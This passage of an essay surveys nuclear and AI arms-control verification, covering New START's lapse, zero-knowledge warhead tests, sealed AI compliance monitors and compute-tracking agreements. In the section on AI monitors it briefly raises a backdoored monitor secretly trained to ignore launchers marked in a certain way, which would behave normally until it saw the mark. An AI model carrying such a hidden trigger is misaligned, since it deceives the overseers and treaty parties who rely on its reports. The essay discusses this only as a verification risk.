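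These arrangements have collapsed. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its part in New START's transparency process a year after invading Ukraine, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War* recounts. The United States then stopped sharing data too. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. President Trump had declined Putin's offer to keep its main limits for another year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026).

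The old limits were 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 missiles and bombers on each side, and nothing has replaced them. The week the limits expired, American and Russian negotiators agreed that they should start new talks quickly (Africanews, *US Russia seek new arms talks as last nuclear pact expires*, 2026). In November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

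Satellites can count silos, but they can't see how many warheads are on the missiles inside. If a country has 400 missiles that each carry one to three warheads, its rival knows only that it has between 400 and 1,200 warheads. A cautious rival may plan for the higher number.

In *Inspections without Inspectors*, Morić and Korda (2025) propose replacing on-site inspections with "cooperative technical means." For example, a country could bring its mobile launchers into the open at an agreed time so that a rival's satellite could count them. The 1991 START treaty already required such displays on request. The launchers would be exposed only briefly before driving off to hide again, but a display would be much more dangerous if the rival could track them as they left.

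### Checking a warhead without learning its design

A treaty that limited warheads in storage would need a way to check that an object is a real warhead. An X-ray or neutron image would help, but it would also reveal the design. In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a solution based on zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a claim is true without telling them anything else.

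An example with marbles illustrates the idea. Alice has two cups that she says hold the same number of marbles, and she wants to convince Bob without revealing the number. If each cup holds 30, she secretly puts 70 marbles in each of two buckets. Bob chooses which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts the marbles in both. He finds 100 in each, so he knows the cups matched but not how many marbles they held.

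Alice could try to cheat with cups of 30 and 40 by preparing buckets of 70 and 60. But she doesn't know how Bob will pair them, so she has only an even chance of success. If they repeat the test ten times, she has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of fooling him every time.

For a warhead, neutrons take the place of marbles. Inspectors begin with one warhead they believe is real, perhaps chosen from a missile in service, and compare it with the object they want to check. The host country loads two sets of detectors with a secret count, the reverse of a real warhead's image. The inspectors choose which set goes behind which object. They then fire neutrons through both objects, and the detectors count how many get through at each point.

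Suppose about 300 neutrons pass through a real warhead at one point. The host prepares the detector there with a count of about 700, so it ends up at about 1,000. Other points start with different counts but also end at about 1,000, so the inspectors see a blank image. If the host has replaced part of the warhead with a lighter metal that lets through 450 neutrons, that point will read about 1,150. Random variation is usually about 30 either way, so the fake would stand out. The host must also include the right amount of random variation in the secret counts, or the noise pattern could reveal the design.

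The proposed detectors contain tiny drops of liquid that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them. They use no electronics, so neither side has to worry about hidden software. In 2016 Sébastien Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and Francesco d'Errico showed in an experiment that the method could tell whether two arrangements of aluminum and steel cubes matched. In 2018 researchers at MIT tested a related method that uses a beam of high-energy photons and a foil of secret composition. It distinguished stand-ins for real and fake warheads in a practical amount of time.

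These experiments show that the physics works, but no treaty has used either method. A mistake could also harm an honest host, because if a real warhead were slightly out of position, the image would no longer be blank and might reveal something about the design. The test covers only objects the host presents, so it can't rule out warheads hidden elsewhere.

### AI that reports only compliance

AI could extend this idea to things that are harder to measure than a warhead. A sealed system could study detailed images of a country's bases and tell the other side only whether the number of launchers was within the limit.

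Such a system would do the job of the neutral monitor that Coe and Vaynman suggest as one way around the trade-off. But both sides would have to trust it, and neutral monitors have been infiltrated before, as when American spies got into the UN inspection teams in Iraq. An AI monitor would have no nationality and would not take bribes, but the people who built and maintained it could tamper with it. The country under inspection might fear that the software was secretly sending out the locations of its launchers. Its rival might fear that someone had trained the system to ignore any launcher with a certain mark on its roof. Testing might not reveal such training, because the system would behave normally until it saw the mark.

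Even an honest system could reveal too much if the rival could choose the questions. Suppose the system reported whether a launcher was in any area the rival named. The rival could ask about half the country, then half of the remaining area, and so on. Twenty answers would narrow the launcher's location to about a millionth of the country. The two sides would therefore have to fix the questions in advance, for instance by allowing only one national total each month.

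False alarms would be another problem. If the system checked 500 sites every day and wrongly flagged a compliant site once in 1,000 checks, it would raise about 180 false alarms a year. Coe and Vaynman's basic model leaves out false alarms, but they note that frequent ones would make a deal harder to sustain, because a state might be punished even if it complied. The accused country could clear itself by showing the original images, but the sealed system is meant to keep those images secret.

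### Can anyone tell military AI from civilian AI?

AI programs are hard to monitor with any of these methods. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. The same model can plan commercial deliveries or military supply shipments, and the same drone software can survey crops or look for targets. To find out which a rival was doing, inspectors might have to see its code, training data and plans for use, which contain military and commercial secrets.

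Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). IAEA inspectors can visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about the host's tanks or aircraft, but any inspection of a country's leading AI models would expose more.

One proposal is to make military AI easier to recognize. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would agree that military systems must carry a digital watermark, use distinctive hardware or run on separate networks. Governments have created such differences before, usually for other reasons. Early long-range missiles and space rockets looked much alike, but they became easy to tell apart once the superpowers moved their missiles into underground silos and kept launching space rockets from above ground.

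Companies might join to keep their customers. Vaynman and Volpe point out that American chemical firms stood to lose up to $600 million a year if they were shut out of markets regulated by the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments buy a lot of AI and could refuse to buy from firms that ignored the rules.

This plan is weak because a government with a secret military system would leave off the watermark. Its rivals would still have to tell an unmarked military system from a civilian one, the problem the plan was meant to solve. Armed forces are also buying the same models as everyone else, which makes the two kinds of system harder to tell apart. The standards might still help with weapons that outsiders can see, such as missiles and ships. Vaynman and Volpe accept that their plan works only if cheating would bring a small, temporary advantage.

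### Counting computation instead

Some researchers propose monitoring how much computing power a country uses, so that inspectors wouldn't have to tell military models from civilian ones. A limit on very large training runs could apply to both. Training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips and a great deal of electricity, and a large data center is hard to hide.

Daley considers an agreement in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size before it began. This would reduce the risk of surprise without limiting what either could build. Data centers would keep records that are hard to alter unnoticed. A joint body would compare these records with each country's stock of chips and could ask to visit if the figures didn't match.

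*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check what a country is doing with its chips, including security features inside the chips, separate devices attached to them, and programs for whistleblowers. A cheater would have to defeat several of these at once. But much of the technology did not yet exist or had not faced serious attempts to break it.

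One possible check on AI training resembles the warhead test. A laboratory could divide a training run into thousands of segments and publish a code for each segment's records that would reveal any later change to them. Inspectors would choose some segments at random, and a sealed computer guarded by both sides would repeat them and report only whether the results matched the records. If 1 percent of the records were false, checking 300 segments would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false record. But the inspectors would still need to know that the laboratory had declared all its chips.

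This answers part of Vaynman and Volpe's objection, because inspectors could check the amount of computation without reading the model's code themselves. But according to Daley, records of chip use could still expose how quickly a country can gather computing power, which sites do secret work and how a laboratory runs its experiments. He reports that researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks. This is encouraging, but it is far from a test against a hostile government.

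Daley also fears a vicious circle. A country that worries about spying will hand over less data, which leaves its rival less certain that the country is complying. The rival's politicians then demand more access, which worries the first country more. Better AI can speed this up by making every piece of data more revealing.

Computing power is also an imperfect measure of what a model can do. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, then after two years a training run using one-ninth of the limit could produce a model that the limit was meant to catch. Models can also gain abilities by using more computation after training. The two countries would have to keep revising the limit, and the country that was ahead might object.

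The leading country might not want to give warning. Daley thinks the agreement is plausible only if neither side expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. If either does, declaring a training run could also alarm a country's rival enough that it attacks, as in the earlier example of a state that learns its power is about to decline.

Even with a good technical system, governments would have to decide how much doubt they could accept. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Scientists from several countries later spent two decades testing ways to detect such explosions before governments negotiated a full ban. Daley wants similar joint tests for AI to start before governments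 fix their positions. He wants them to run in much shorter cycles, because the chips and training methods would be obsolete long before a 20-year program ended.
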